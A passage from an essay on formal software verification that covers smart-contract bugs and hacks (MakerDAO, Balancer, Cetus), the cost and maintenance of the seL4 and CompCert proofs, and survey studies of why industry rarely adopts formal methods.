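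MakerDAO's contracts issue DAI, a token meant to be worth one dollar, as loans against other tokens. Their central accounting rule is that the total amount of DAI equals the borrowers' debts plus any debt not backed by collateral. An earlier project, DappHub's *k-dss*, had specified and verified the contracts one function at a time. Barry and Kirstein's *When Invariants Aren't* describes an attempt to prove the accounting rule itself with the Certora Prover, which automatically tries to prove that every function preserves the rule. It found a counterexample in the function *init*.

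For each type of collateral, the contract stores a basic debt and a rate that grows with interest, and multiplies them to get the amount owed. A basic debt of 100 at a rate of 1.1025 (two years' interest at 5%) means a debt of 110.25 DAI. *Init* is meant to set the rate to 1 for a new type of collateral, but it checks only that the rate is 0. Another function can set the rate of an old type back to 0. If *init* then runs, the rate becomes 1 and a debt of 100 DAI appears, although nobody has received any DAI.

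People had trusted the rule since 2018, and by May 2022 there was about $6.5 billion of DAI. No money was at risk, because only MakerDAO's governance and the contracts it trusts can call the two functions. MakerDAO planned to include the fix only in future versions for other blockchains.

The security company Trail of Bits doubts that finding such bugs requires formal verification. In *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024), its engineers wrote the same accounting rule as a test, and their fuzzer, Echidna, found a violation in less than a minute. They then reproduced a bug that Certora had found in Compound V3, a lending contract, and Echidna found it within minutes. The contract used sixteen bits to record which tokens a borrower had put up as collateral, but one operation kept only eight of those bits, so the contract could overlook some collateral and liquidate a fully backed loan.

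Trail of Bits' engineers already knew that both rules were false, but Echidna still had to find the sequence of calls that broke them. MakerDAO had used fuzzing too, so presumably nobody had run a fuzzer on this rule. Trail of Bits, which sells help with writing invariants, estimates that writing good ones is 80% of the work. Certora's researchers seem to agree. *WIP* (Bernardi, Dor and colleagues, 2020) calls specification the hardest part of verifying a contract.

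Trail of Bits also struggled to find public examples of bugs that only formal verification had exposed. Certora has since published others. For example, Certora (2026) reports that attempts to prove rules about the whole of Suilend, a lending protocol, exposed several flaws, none critical.

### Balancer and Cetus

According to BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026), attackers took more than $125 million from the trading protocol Balancer and projects derived from it on 3 November 2025, and about $45 million was reportedly recovered. The flaw resembled the one in the rounding example. When a trader asked for an exact amount of a token, the contract rounded that amount down before calculating the payment. A comment in the code shows that the programmers knew the rounding could go the wrong way but expected the effect to be minimal.

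Balancer's pools also let people trade shares in the pool and owe the pool shares until the end of a transaction. The attackers exchanged shares they didn't have for most of the pool's tokens, which left the pool so small that rounding mattered. Further trades then lowered the value of what remained in the pool, and with it the price of a share, so the attackers could buy the shares they owed for much less than they had received for them.

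Certora formally verified part of this code in 2022. Its *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists two properties that the company proved: users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total, and the contract never issues new shares without an increase in its assets. Neither property restricts individual trades or the direction of rounding. As with Spectre, nobody had specified the property that the attackers violated. Certora had also simplified the pool's price calculations to make the proofs manageable, and it acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors.

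In hindsight, Certora identified two properties that would have exposed the flaw: exchanging one token for another and back must never produce a gain, and no operation may reduce the value of a share. But stating these properties might not have been enough, because the verification tool must also be able to handle the arithmetic. Even in Balancer's next version, which is simpler, the calculations were too complex for a complete proof, so Certora proved the first property only for simplified pools.

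Choosing which way to round is also harder in a real pool than in the example, because the contract converts and rounds several amounts during each trade. In *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), Trail of Bits no longer considers "round in the protocol's favour" a sufficient rule, and recommends documenting and testing invariants thoroughly.

Cetus, a trading protocol on the blockchain Sui, lost $223 million on 22 May 2025, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. A few days later, about $162 million of it was still frozen in two accounts. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) explains the cause, a faulty overflow check. A function had to multiply a number by 2⁶⁴ and fit the result into 256 bits, so the number had to be smaller than 2¹⁹², but the check accepted anything up to 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹². The attacker made the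 number slightly larger than 2¹⁹², so the result lost its leading bit and became tiny. The contract then charged a single unit of a token for an enormous stake in the pool.

Three companies had audited Cetus's code, but audits are expert reviews, not proofs. Dedaub's history of the code mentions no formal verification. One auditor, OtterSec, had found a similar overflow in an earlier version written for another blockchain. The programmers introduced the new error when they adapted the code for Sui. Rekt's *Cetus* reports that Zellic, which completed the last audit about six weeks before the theft, said the faulty library was outside the audit's scope.

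Formal verification would have suited this function well because its specification fits in one sentence. The function must either report an overflow or return exactly 2⁶⁴ times its input. A solver would probably have found the counterexample 2¹⁹² quickly, though a test at that boundary would have found it too. Kuna Labs' *Sui Prover*, a developer's account, says the usual proof tool for the language was not available on Sui in earlier years.

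### Thefts that bypassed the contract

In April 2026 an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO by compromising the one outside signer that confirmed messages from other blockchains. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) reports that the contract released the money as designed. KelpDAO had chosen to require only one signer when it could have required several, and the audit of the contract did not cover that choice. Earlier the same month, Drift lost $285 million after attackers spent weeks deceiving the people who approved its transactions.

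Runtime Verification describes KelpDAO's contracts as audited and mentions no formal verification. A proof about the contract alone could still have succeeded by assuming that the signer was honest. The company, which sells formal modelling, argues that a model of the whole system would have revealed the danger if it included the possibility of a compromised signer. This is plausible, but the modeller would have had to doubt the signer, much as a modeller of the 737 MAX would have had to doubt that pilots would react promptly.

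In February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit through the Safe wallet. Park and colleagues list the wallet's contract, under its older name Gnosis Safe, among those verified with the tool they used on the deposit contract. According to CVJ.CH's *OpenZeppelin-Mitgründer bezeichnet gesamten DeFi-Bereich als unsicher*, the attackers broke into a developer's computer and altered the wallet's web interface so that it sent them the money. It is unclear whether Bybit used the verified version, but the theft did not require a bug in the contract.

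In November 2026 Chainflip lost about $4.86 million to a withdrawal with a valid signature, although signing is supposed to take at least 100 of its 150 validators. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) reports that investigators suspect a stolen key. Each withdrawal carries a number that normally goes up by one. The contract accepted the attacker's withdrawal with a 39-digit number, when the next should have been around 315,000. A stricter check on the number would have rejected that withdrawal, but a thief with the complete key could have supplied the right number.

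Faulty code also continued to cost money in 2026. *Hacker turns 25 cents into 46 billion fake Bitcoins to steal $770,000*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Symbiosis lost at least $770,000 in September because its contract did not check that a fee was positive. The thief used another flaw to gain an administrator's powers, then set a negative fee, so the contract added money to each transfer instead of deducting it. In the same month, according to Rekt, someone used a software fault to drain $320 million from the Liquid Network and then returned about 85% of the bitcoin. It is unclear whether anyone had formally verified either system.

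### Stronger attackers

AI systems are making it cheaper to look for such flaws. CVJ.CH reports that in tests in March 2026, AI agents working on their own exploited 72% of contracts with known vulnerabilities, while specialised security agents detected 92% of vulnerabilities. The two kinds of agent may not have been tested on the same contracts. Some of the known flaws may also have been in the agents' training data, so these rates don't show how often an agent would find a new flaw in a contract that people believe is sound.

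Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of the security company OpenZeppelin, argues that these tools help attackers more than defenders, because a defender must fix every flaw and an attacker needs only one. If a contract has ten flaws and a defender's tool has an independent 92% chance of finding each, the tool will find all ten only 43% of the time. A proof avoids this problem for the property it covers, but stronger attackers will also find gaps in specifications sooner. At Balancer, about three years passed between Certora's proofs and the theft.

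### No count of verified contracts

Large thefts on a blockchain are hard to hide, so failures are less likely to go unreported than in company case reports. But there seems to be no reliable count of verified and unverified contracts, so nobody can compare how often each kind loses money. Even with a count, the comparison would be difficult, because contracts that hold more money are both more likely to be verified and more attractive to thieves. If a tenth of contracts were verified and held half the money, and attackers divided their attempts in proportion to the money, each verified contract would face nine times as many attempts as each unverified one. If both kinds then lost money equally often, the verified contracts would be much harder to rob.

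A useful count would also record what each proof covered. People could call both the deposit contract and Balancer's contract formally verified, but Runtime Verification proved almost everything the deposit contract does within a single transaction, while Certora's published list for Balancer contains two accounting rules.

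## What proofs cost to write and to maintain

Runtime Verification spent seven person-weeks on its first proof of Ethereum's deposit contract, while the original proof of seL4 took about twenty person-years. Published effort figures vary this much partly because the programs differ in size and partly because the teams counted different things. Abandoned projects rarely appear in these figures. Klein and colleagues mention one, Verisoft XT, which set out to prove the functional correctness of Microsoft's hypervisor Hyper-V but abandoned that proof and demonstrated some of its techniques on a small, idealised hypervisor instead.

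### Lines of proof and lines of code

People often measure the cost of a proof by its proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof per line of verified code. The table gives this ratio for several programs whose proofs people wrote by hand or with automatic provers. BilbyFS is a file system for flash memory, written in the language Cogent. The Cogent compiler produces C code and a proof that the C matches the Cogent program, so people only have to prove the Cogent version correct. Heiser, whose group developed BilbyFS, gives the figures for two of its operations in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on his blog, microkerneldude. The figures for CompCert come from Donaldson.

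| Program | Lines of program | Lines of proof | Ratio | What the team proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009 | 8,700 of C | 165,000 or 200,000 | 19 or 23 | Functional correctness of the C code |
| CompCert in 2009 | 6,000 of Rocq | 32,000 | 5 | Compiled programs behave like their source |
| AWS authorisation engine | 2,751 of Dafny | 11,570, including the specification | 4 | The engine follows its specification |
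| BilbyFS, *sync* operation | 300 of Cogent | 5,700 | 19 | Functional correctness |
| BilbyFS, *iget* operation | 200 of Cogent | 1,800 | 9 | Functional correctness |
| Typical on-board train software | 100,000 of B | 23,000 proof obligations, about 3,900 proved by people | Not comparable | Invariants and refinement |

The ratio for seL4 is about four times that for CompCert, partly because the seL4 team had to reason about pointers in C. CompCert's developers wrote it in the language of their proof assistant, which has no pointers. CompCert has another 4,000 lines that define the meaning of its languages. For the AWS engine and the train software, automatic provers found many of the proof steps, so nobody had to write them down. A low ratio can reflect a better tool, a weaker property or longer lines rather than a program that is easier to verify.

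Heiser makes a more basic objection in microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025). Comparing proof-to-code ratios makes sense only if proof size grows in proportion to program size, and he argues that it grows much faster. In BilbyFS, *sync* has one and a half times as many lines as *iget* but more than three times as much proof.

The BilbyFS figures don't clearly support the inference in Heiser's earlier post that Cogent reduces the ratio, because *sync* has the same ratio as seL4's refinement proofs and a line of Cogent isn't equivalent to a line of C. The figures for effort are more encouraging, since verification took 1.4 person-years per thousand lines for seL4 and 0.6 for BilbyFS. Heiser cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this difference, because the verified parts of BilbyFS are small and the file system divides into modules more easily than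 a fast kernel does.

### What the seL4 figures include

Published accounts put the seL4 proof at 165,000 or 200,000 lines, and the effort at 11, 20 or 25 person-years. These figures are consistent but cover different work. According to Donaldson, the 165,000 lines are the refinement proofs, and the 200,000 also include frameworks, libraries and generated proofs. Klein and colleagues break down the effort as follows.

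| Work | Person-years | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 | 8 |
| Proving that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 | 11 |
| Preparing the two specifications | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Building general frameworks, tools and libraries | 9 | 20.5 |
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 | 22.7 |

These estimates are rough because the team kept careful weekly records only for some of its later proofs. The figure of 25 person-years comes from Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* and also includes exploratory work and models that the team never used in the final proof.

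Klein and colleagues put the cost at $362 per line of code for the 22.7 person-years, whereas Klein's own article puts it at about $700 for the 25. For 8,700 lines, the first estimate comes to about $3.1 million, or $139,000 per person-year, and the second to $6.1 million, or $244,000 per person-year. The longer list of work adds only 10% to the effort, so most of the difference comes from the price put on a year's work.

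Two different calculations also give a cost of less than $400 a line. The $362 figure covers everything in the table at the lower price, while Klein's figure of less than $350 covers only the roughly twelve person-years spent on verifying the kernel itself, at the higher price. Later accounts confuse what these figures cover. microkerneldude gives less than $400 as the cost without tools and libraries, but cites the article in which the $362 includes them. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) describes the $362 as the cost of the correctness proof, although it also includes the cost of the kernel itself.

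### Compared with ordinary and certified kernels

A team in Karlsruhe built Pistachio, a comparable microkernel without a proof, in about six person-years. SLOCCount, which estimates development effort from the number of lines of code, gives four person-years for an unverified kernel of seL4's size. The whole seL4 project took almost six times the effort SLOCCount estimates. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report roughly the same ratio in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, a "factor of five" over good ordinary engineering.

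Heiser's post and Klein (2016), in *Proof Engineering*, put the difference at only two to three times. Excluding the nine person-years spent on frameworks and tools would give about this result, since the remaining 13.7 person-years are 2.3 times Pistachio's six. This is fair for a team that already has the tools and knows how to use them, but a company starting from nothing would have to acquire both.

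The seL4 team expected a second kernel to take much less work. Klein and colleagues estimated eight person-years including the proof, and Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts it at less than ten. Potts and colleagues, some of whom worked for a company that planned to use seL4 in its products, expected the cost to halve to about $200 a line. These forecasts come from people who wanted others to adopt the method, and Klein's estimate assumes that the same team would do the work.

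The seL4 team also compares its costs with those of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The team quotes an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line of code for level 6 of the scheme's seven assurance levels. At that price, seL4 would cost $8.7 million. (The team's 2009 paper gave $10,000 a line, which Klein and colleagues later called an embarrassing typo.) Heiser traces a similar figure to an estimate that the company Green Hills made around 2006 for its own high-assurance microkernel, so the rule of thumb may rest on very little data.

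Even at $700 a line, seL4 cost less than the Green Hills estimate of $1,000 a line. Its proof also covers the code, whereas the highest Common Criteria level requires proofs only about a model of the design. But the Green Hills estimate included evaluation and certification, which the seL4 figures do not. Klein acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because certification involves more than verification and mostly concerns security properties rather than functional correctness.

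### Predicting the size of a proof

Quoting a price for a proof requires estimating its size in advance. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* summarises three studies in which the seL4 group looked for ways to do this.

In *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues isolated the specification and code behind each operation that seL4 offers to programs. The length of the executable specification had a correlation of 0.95 with the length of the C code. Function points, a standard way to estimate a program's size from its requirements, had a correlation of only 0.19. A formal specification can therefore help predict how much code programmers will have to write, before anyone starts a proof.

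*Productivity for Proof Engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared the size of proofs with the effort of writing them. The number of lines accounted for 91% of the variation in effort across the main seL4 proofs and specifications, and 93% across 24 contributions by individual engineers. The two comparisons gave quite different rates of work, perhaps because one counted the lines in the finished proof and the other counted every line that changed along the way. As a rough guide, 165,000 lines in 11 person-years is 15,000 lines per person-year.

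The most important result concerns the statement that a team wants to prove. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other Isabelle projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. They measured a statement's size, *s*, by how many different definitions it involves, and counted all the lines needed to prove it. In every project, the proof grew roughly with the square of the statement:

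lines of proof = *c* × *s*²

Suppose *c* is 0.1. A statement with 100 definitions then needs 1,000 lines of proof, and one with 200 needs 4,000. At 15,000 lines a year, doubling the statement increases the work from about 3.5 weeks to about 14.

Invariants are one likely reason that the amount of proof grows quadratically. In a kernel with 20 operations and 40 invariants, the team must prove that every operation preserves every invariant, which takes 800 small proofs. Doubling both numbers raises the total to 3,200.

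This relation also explains Heiser's objection to ratios. If the statement grows in proportion to the code, doubling a program's size doubles its proof-to-code ratio, even with the same team and tools.

The formula can't yet be used to price a proof. The value of *c* varied widely between projects, so a company can't simply use seL4's. The fit was also much weaker until the researchers excluded definitions that appeared in the statement but were never used in the proof. An expert might guess which those are, but nobody can be sure until the proof is complete. A later study of the whole Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs, found a good fit in only about 50 of some 200 entries, though software proofs were prominent among those 50. Any such formula can also fail for mathematically deep statements such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state but took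 centuries to prove.

### The critique of 1979

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification would never work for real software. One of their main reasons was that real programs change all the time, and a one-line change can alter a program's behaviour in ways that nobody predicts. They saw no reason to believe that a proof of the old version would make the new version easier to verify, so verifying each new version might take as much work as the first proof.

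De Millo and his co-authors also argued that nobody would read such proofs. Mathematicians trust a theorem partly because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it in their own work. They doubted that anyone would do this with a hypothetical 20,000-line proof of a 300-line program.

The evidence at the time supported the critics. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code. The simplifications that made proof possible also made the kernel ten times slower. Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that the critics had made some excellent observations. But he objected that they had contrasted a reasonable approach to engineering with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

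Proof assistants have largely resolved the point about readers, because a small program now checks every step. People still have to read the specification, but the proof can be long and dull. The seL4 team's experience tests the point about maintenance.

### Changing a verified kernel

The seL4 team kept changing the kernel during the original proof and after it. Klein and colleagues recorded what some of the changes cost.

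| Change | Work to verify it |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation, about one day to program | 2 to 3 days |
| System call that combines several existing ones, one day to design and program | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Hand-optimised fast path for messages | About 5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, several person-months to design and program | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
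| Reply capabilities, less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

None of these changes took as much effort as the first proof. Even adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces, which changed 12% of the Haskell prototype and enlarged it by 37%, took only about 32% of the time already spent on verification. The strongest version of the 1979 claim is therefore wrong for seL4. The claim is right, however, that a small change can take a great deal of effort. Adding reply capabilities took 17% as much effort as the original proof, several times their share of the code.

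A reply capability lets a program that receives a message answer it once. The kernel creates the capability when the message arrives and deletes it as soon as the program replies. Before the team added reply capabilities, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only in a few controlled situations, because both operations are safe only if many conditions hold. The team now had to prove those conditions at many new points in the code, and some turned out to be false. The engineers therefore had to write special proofs or alter the invariants, and every altered invariant needed a new proof for the whole kernel. By contrast, a local optimisation that leaves the invariants alone affects only the proofs about the optimised code.

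The work of updating proofs also discourages changes. The team tries most modifications in an experimental version, and moves them to the main kernel only after discussing them with the people who will have to update the proof. By 2014 its fastest verified code for passing a message took 227 clock cycles, while the best unverified code took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but didn't think every small gain would be worth the work. Maintenance hours don't account for improvements that the team decided not to make.

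The proof also removes some ordinary maintenance. The verified code needs no bug fixes as long as the proof's assumptions hold, so part of the effort spent on the proof replaces later debugging. In one case, engineers used an invariant from the proof to reduce an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

The seL4 proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015 and more than 600,000 by 2017, although the kernel still had only about 10,000 lines of C. Most of this growth came from new theorems, such as those about security, and from support for new features and processors, rather than from repairs to existing proofs. An automated system rechecks all the proofs after each change and identifies any that fail.

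Larger proofs are still harder to maintain. In *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*, Bourke, Daum and colleagues list problems that programmers would recognise, such as finding existing results, waiting for the computer to recheck an edited proof, and reorganising old material. They built a tool that automatically moves lemmas to the files where they belong.

CompCert has lasted for nearly two decades as well. Its developers have extended the verified part, as they did after the Csmith study, and other researchers have built versions with new optimisations and support for another processor. This is evidence against the prediction that nobody would ever use another person's program proof. The proof is easier to maintain because each translation between two intermediate languages has its own simulation proof. An engineer who improves one translation can usually leave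 the other proofs alone, but changing the meaning of a language affects the translations into and out of it. CompCert's history shows that people can maintain a large proof, but not how many hours this takes.

### Proofs that break without a relevant change

The proofs of seL4 and CompCert mostly break because an engineer has changed something they depend on. Proofs that rely on SMT solvers can also break after an unrelated edit. A person using a proof assistant can write out the argument in as much detail as the machine needs, whereas a Dafny user provides some facts and hints, and the solver searches for the argument again each time the proof is checked.

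The solver's steps depend on the exact form of the problem, so even reordering two assertions can make it take different steps and run out of time. The verifier then rejects a correct program and gives the engineer little information about what to change.

Amazon Web Services has used Dafny heavily. Donaldson reports that its engineers saw verified code stop passing verification after small edits elsewhere, and identified this instability as an obstacle to wider use. The company has published advice on writing Dafny code that is less likely to have this problem. As the authorisation engine's code grew, its team found that the proofs became more fragile and eventually delayed deployments.

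Size may matter so much because a larger program has more proof obligations that an edit can break. Suppose each obligation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing after an unrelated edit, independently of the others. About 10% of edits would then break something in a program with 100 obligations, compared with about 63% in a program with 1,000.

A proof can also stop working when nobody has changed the program. Quentin Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. His *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026) describes some SPARK code for copying blocks of memory that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code hadn't changed, but the latest prover used different heuristics and could no longer complete the proof. Ochem knew that to fix it he would have to find the checks that failed, give the prover more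 time, and add assertions to guide it where that wasn't enough. He estimated that this would take several days, and had put it off for years because he couldn't justify spending that long on code he already knew was correct. He eventually gave the job to an AI agent, which took about an hour.

De Millo and his co-authors thought a sufficiently fanatical researcher might verify a significant program if the program were guaranteed not to change. The prover changed even though Ochem's code did not. A company can avoid this problem by keeping the old prover, but its engineers must then use it for every later change to the code.

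## Why most companies do not use formal methods: surveys and interviews

Most companies never write a formal proof. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, acknowledge many individual successes but see no real change in how industry develops software. To find out why, several groups of researchers have questioned engineers and scientists, most of whom already use formal methods.

### The main studies

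*Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) compared a new survey of industrial use with the most significant surveys of the previous 20 years. *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, by the same team (Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues), reviewed data on 62 projects from a 25-year period. The review found formal methods in many industries, with increasingly strong tools. The remaining difficulties were providing usable tools that fit established ways of working, training people, getting from a first use to a second, and gathering evidence to help companies choose a method. Every project in the review had used formal methods, so the data are better evidence of the problems users face than of what deters other companies.

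*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) invited 170 prominent specialists, chosen from a list of 230 to cover different countries, techniques and kinds of employer, and received 130 replies. One question asked why industry doesn't use formal methods more, and let each expert choose up to 12 of 17 possible reasons. The most common answer, chosen by 71.5%, was that engineers lack training. Two others, each chosen by 66.9%, were that academic tools are limited and poorly maintained, and that formal methods are not properly integrated into industrial design. Only 26.9% chose high cost with no visible immediate benefit, and 13.1% thought other approaches to software quality worked better.

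For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018), Gleirscher and Marmsoler tried to survey ordinary engineers as well as researchers. Starting in August 2017, they advertised a questionnaire in LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and newsletters. They estimate that up to 20,000 people may have seen it, and 216 answered, a response rate of 1% to 2%. Half of the respondents had used formal methods as engineers or consultants and 72% at a university, which means many had done both. Respondents rated seven obstacles as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough one. Coping with large systems ranked as the toughest, followed by skills and education, and maintaining proofs ranked last.

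For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people who use proof assistants or program verifiers to prove that code meets its specification. They had approached 56, mainly through professional contacts. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered one success, one failure, and the main barriers to wider use. Of the 29 interviewees with relevant experience, 19 said that verification takes a lot of expertise, 16 complained about slow automatic tools, 12 raised the problem of maintaining proofs, and 10 brought up cost and benefit. Only nine of the 30 worked in industry, and 17 helped to develop tools they used, but 27 of the interviews covered at least one industrial project.

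### Barriers that recur

Gleirscher and Marmsoler also compared their results with a survey that Stephen Austin and Graeme Parkin published in 1993, which drew 111 replies, mainly from British users of two older specification languages. They obtained a copy only after finishing their own survey, and the conclusions were nearly identical. Four barriers appear in some form in all the studies.

| Barrier | Austin and Parkin | Bicarregui and colleagues | Gleirscher and Marmsoler | Garavel and colleagues | Brugger and colleagues |
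|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Notation and mathematics are hard to understand | Education and training | Second toughest of seven obstacles | 71.5% | 19 of 29 |
| Tools | Lack of appropriate tools | Lack of usable tools | Moderate or tough | 66.9% | 13 of 29 |
| Fit with existing work | Resistance to changes in process | Tools don't fit established processes | Respondents added it themselves | 66.9% | Good fit is a condition of success |
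| Evidence that the method pays | Lack of evidence on costs and benefits | Lack of evidence for choosing a method | Respondents added it themselves | 26.9% chose cost without visible benefit | 10 of 29 |

Gleirscher and Marmsoler judge that tools have improved considerably since 1993, but evidence on costs and benefits only a little. Tools still appear on every later list of obstacles, so either they have not improved enough or people now expect more of them.

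Missing specifications are a more basic obstacle. Eleven of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed said that verification is feasible only when the requirements are well defined, or of little use when they are not. One described the bottleneck as turning the programmer's intention into a formal statement. A company with only a vague idea of what its program should do can still write and sell it, but cannot verify it without a precise specification to check it against.

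Changing requirements make verification harder. The interviewees preferred to verify stable code, because each change may break a proof. But they also recommended starting verification early, so that programmers can design the code to make proof easier. Early code usually changes the most, so the two recommendations conflict, as Brugger and colleagues acknowledge.

Management support for formal methods is hard to win because few managers understand them. Of the experts who answered Garavel and colleagues, 57.7% said that managers don't know about formal methods, and one wrote that the methods will succeed in industry only when a chief executive makes them a priority. Fifteen of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to communicate with people outside the field. One saw only two options, asking for trust or laying out all the issues.

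### Where experts and practitioners disagree

The rankings depend heavily on which answers the researchers offered. The clearest disagreement seems to be about scale. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents rated it the toughest obstacle, while the list of 17 reasons for low adoption offered to the experts did not include it. Yet when asked about research priorities, 70% of the experts chose scalability, more than chose anything else. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's list left out cost, so respondents had to write it in.

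The disagreement about proof maintenance is better explained by the methods participants used. Brugger and colleagues, who found it to be one of five main barriers, spoke only to people who prove things about code. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found it to be the least of seven worries, but many of their respondents used model checking, which engineers can often just run again after a change. In their sample, users of theorem proving were more likely than users of model checking to call maintenance tough.

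Opinions also differ on whether formal methods pay. About 86% of the experts thought they are profitable sooner or later, though most of these expected to wait at least until the medium term. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees called verification "ridiculously expensive", and another said it doesn't make sense for most companies today, except in specific cases. Most people in both groups were academics, so this isn't simply a division between universities and industry. People may answer more cautiously after describing their own projects than when they assess a whole field.

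### Ignorance or good judgement?

One explanation for low adoption is that engineers lack the knowledge and tools to use methods that would benefit them. Anthony Hall defended part of this view in his 1990 article "Seven Myths of Formal Methods". He rejected the myth that formal methods require highly trained mathematicians, arguing that the work is mostly writing specifications and that the mathematics involved is easy enough for any practising engineer. If he was right, companies are avoiding formal methods because of a misconception that training should correct.

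Donaldson disagrees on both points. In his experience, specifications are harder to write than Hall claimed, and using the tools takes much more than specification, often including proofs. He attributes the limited impact of formal methods to four problems of scale, including the length of proofs, the number of states that automatic methods must explore, and the difficulty of handling real programming languages. Researchers often develop a method for a small, tidy language, but a company's code contains macros, inline assembly and calls to other languages. A tool that cannot process these is useless to the company, however well trained its engineers are. Donaldson thinks universities give researchers too little credit for making tools handle such code.

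His fourth problem is team size. Programmers often work in small, independent steps, but a small change to the code can require a large change to a proof someone else is writing. Dividing a proof among people requires stable boundaries between its parts, and members of the seL4 project reported that such boundaries are rare.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler's data give Donaldson some support. Respondents with more than three years' experience called the obstacles, especially scale, tough more often than beginners did. If the obstacles were mainly misconceptions, experienced respondents should have called them tough less often. They were also more likely to want to use the methods again, which supports Hall, but people who tried formal methods and gave up are less likely to have answered the questionnaire.

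The rival explanation is that companies correctly judge that most of their bugs cost less than proofs would. If so, even people with the necessary skills and tools would use formal methods selectively, and they do. Of the 29 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, 22 said that the decision to use formal methods depends on how critical the software is. By 2025, Amazon Web Services had been using TLA+ for more than a decade, but nobody had modelled the DNS system that failed that year. Chip designers can buy professional tools for property checking, but only about a third of projects in the Siemens surveys used it.

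Rejecting formal methods can be the right decision for one project but the wrong one in the long run. Gleirscher and Marmsoler cite earlier work in which later uses of a formal method added as little as a tenth of the effort that the first did. Suppose a company makes many similar components and expects bugs in each to cost it $200,000. The first proof costs $1 million, including training and tools, and each later one costs $100,000. Even if the proofs prevent all the bugs, the company loses $800,000 on the first component. It gains $100,000 on each later one, so it breaks even on the ninth. A manager who considers only the first component will reject formal methods, and the company will never acquire the skills that would make later proofs cheaper.

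The example shows that the two explanations are compatible, because a lack of skills and tools makes proofs more expensive. Companies' judgements about cost better explain why they use formal methods mostly for software whose failure would be very expensive. The lack of skills and tools helps explain why failure has to be so expensive before proof is worthwhile.

A company may also judge its own costs correctly and still do less verification than would be best for everyone else. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022, and argue that such losses justify investment in formal verification. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these failures a proof would have prevented. It also doesn't show that the companies miscalculated, because a company that sells faulty software may leave its customers to bear much of the loss.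 One expert in the 2020 survey complained that companies escape the consequences of bad development, and others wanted regulation to change this.

### What came before adoption

None of these studies drew a random sample of companies, and most respondents were already interested in formal methods. The reasons people give may also differ from the reasons companies act on. The experts blamed managers' ignorance, but nobody asked a sample of managers. Many specialists teach, which may make them more likely to cite a lack of training. The history of companies that did adopt formal methods gives a partial check on these answers.

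Intel adopted formal methods after its $475 million charge for the Pentium bug. RATP, the Paris Metro operator, required the B-method for Météor. At Amazon, Chris Newcombe championed formal methods from within the company, and they had an early success with DynamoDB. Airbus could build on its own research projects but still needed the certification authorities' consent.

In each of these cases, the company had a reason to use formal methods and then hired or trained the people it needed, without a general improvement in engineers' training coming first. Railway teams, for example, typically manage with one resident expert. This suggests that a shortage of skills is less of an obstacle to a company with a strong motive than the surveys imply. But companies that had a strong motive, tried formal methods and failed for lack of skills would be missing from this history, so the shortage may matter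 more than these cases indicate.

Training may also do little for people who see no use for formal methods. Bernardi and colleagues have taught formal methods and static analysis for nearly a decade, and report that the vast majority of their students don't understand why a mathematical approach deserves any attention.

The history also seems to contradict Gleirscher and Marmsoler's finding that regulators are a minor motive compared with private interest. But they asked individuals, and an engineer may enjoy formal methods while the employer pays for them because a customer or an authority insists. Gleirscher and Marmsoler add that safety standards don't strictly require formal methods even at the highest levels, and that regulators could become a stronger motive if the standards did require them.

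Amazon's experience fits the view of one commenter in the survey by Garavel and colleagues. The commenter thought that a company's size does not matter, and that success depends on the company's motivation, an obvious business opportunity, and a local champion who can overcome internal resistance. But the champion may leave or change jobs before anyone else has learned the method. This could be one reason companies had trouble getting from a first use to a second, as Bicarregui and colleagues found.

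## Lighter methods compared with full proof

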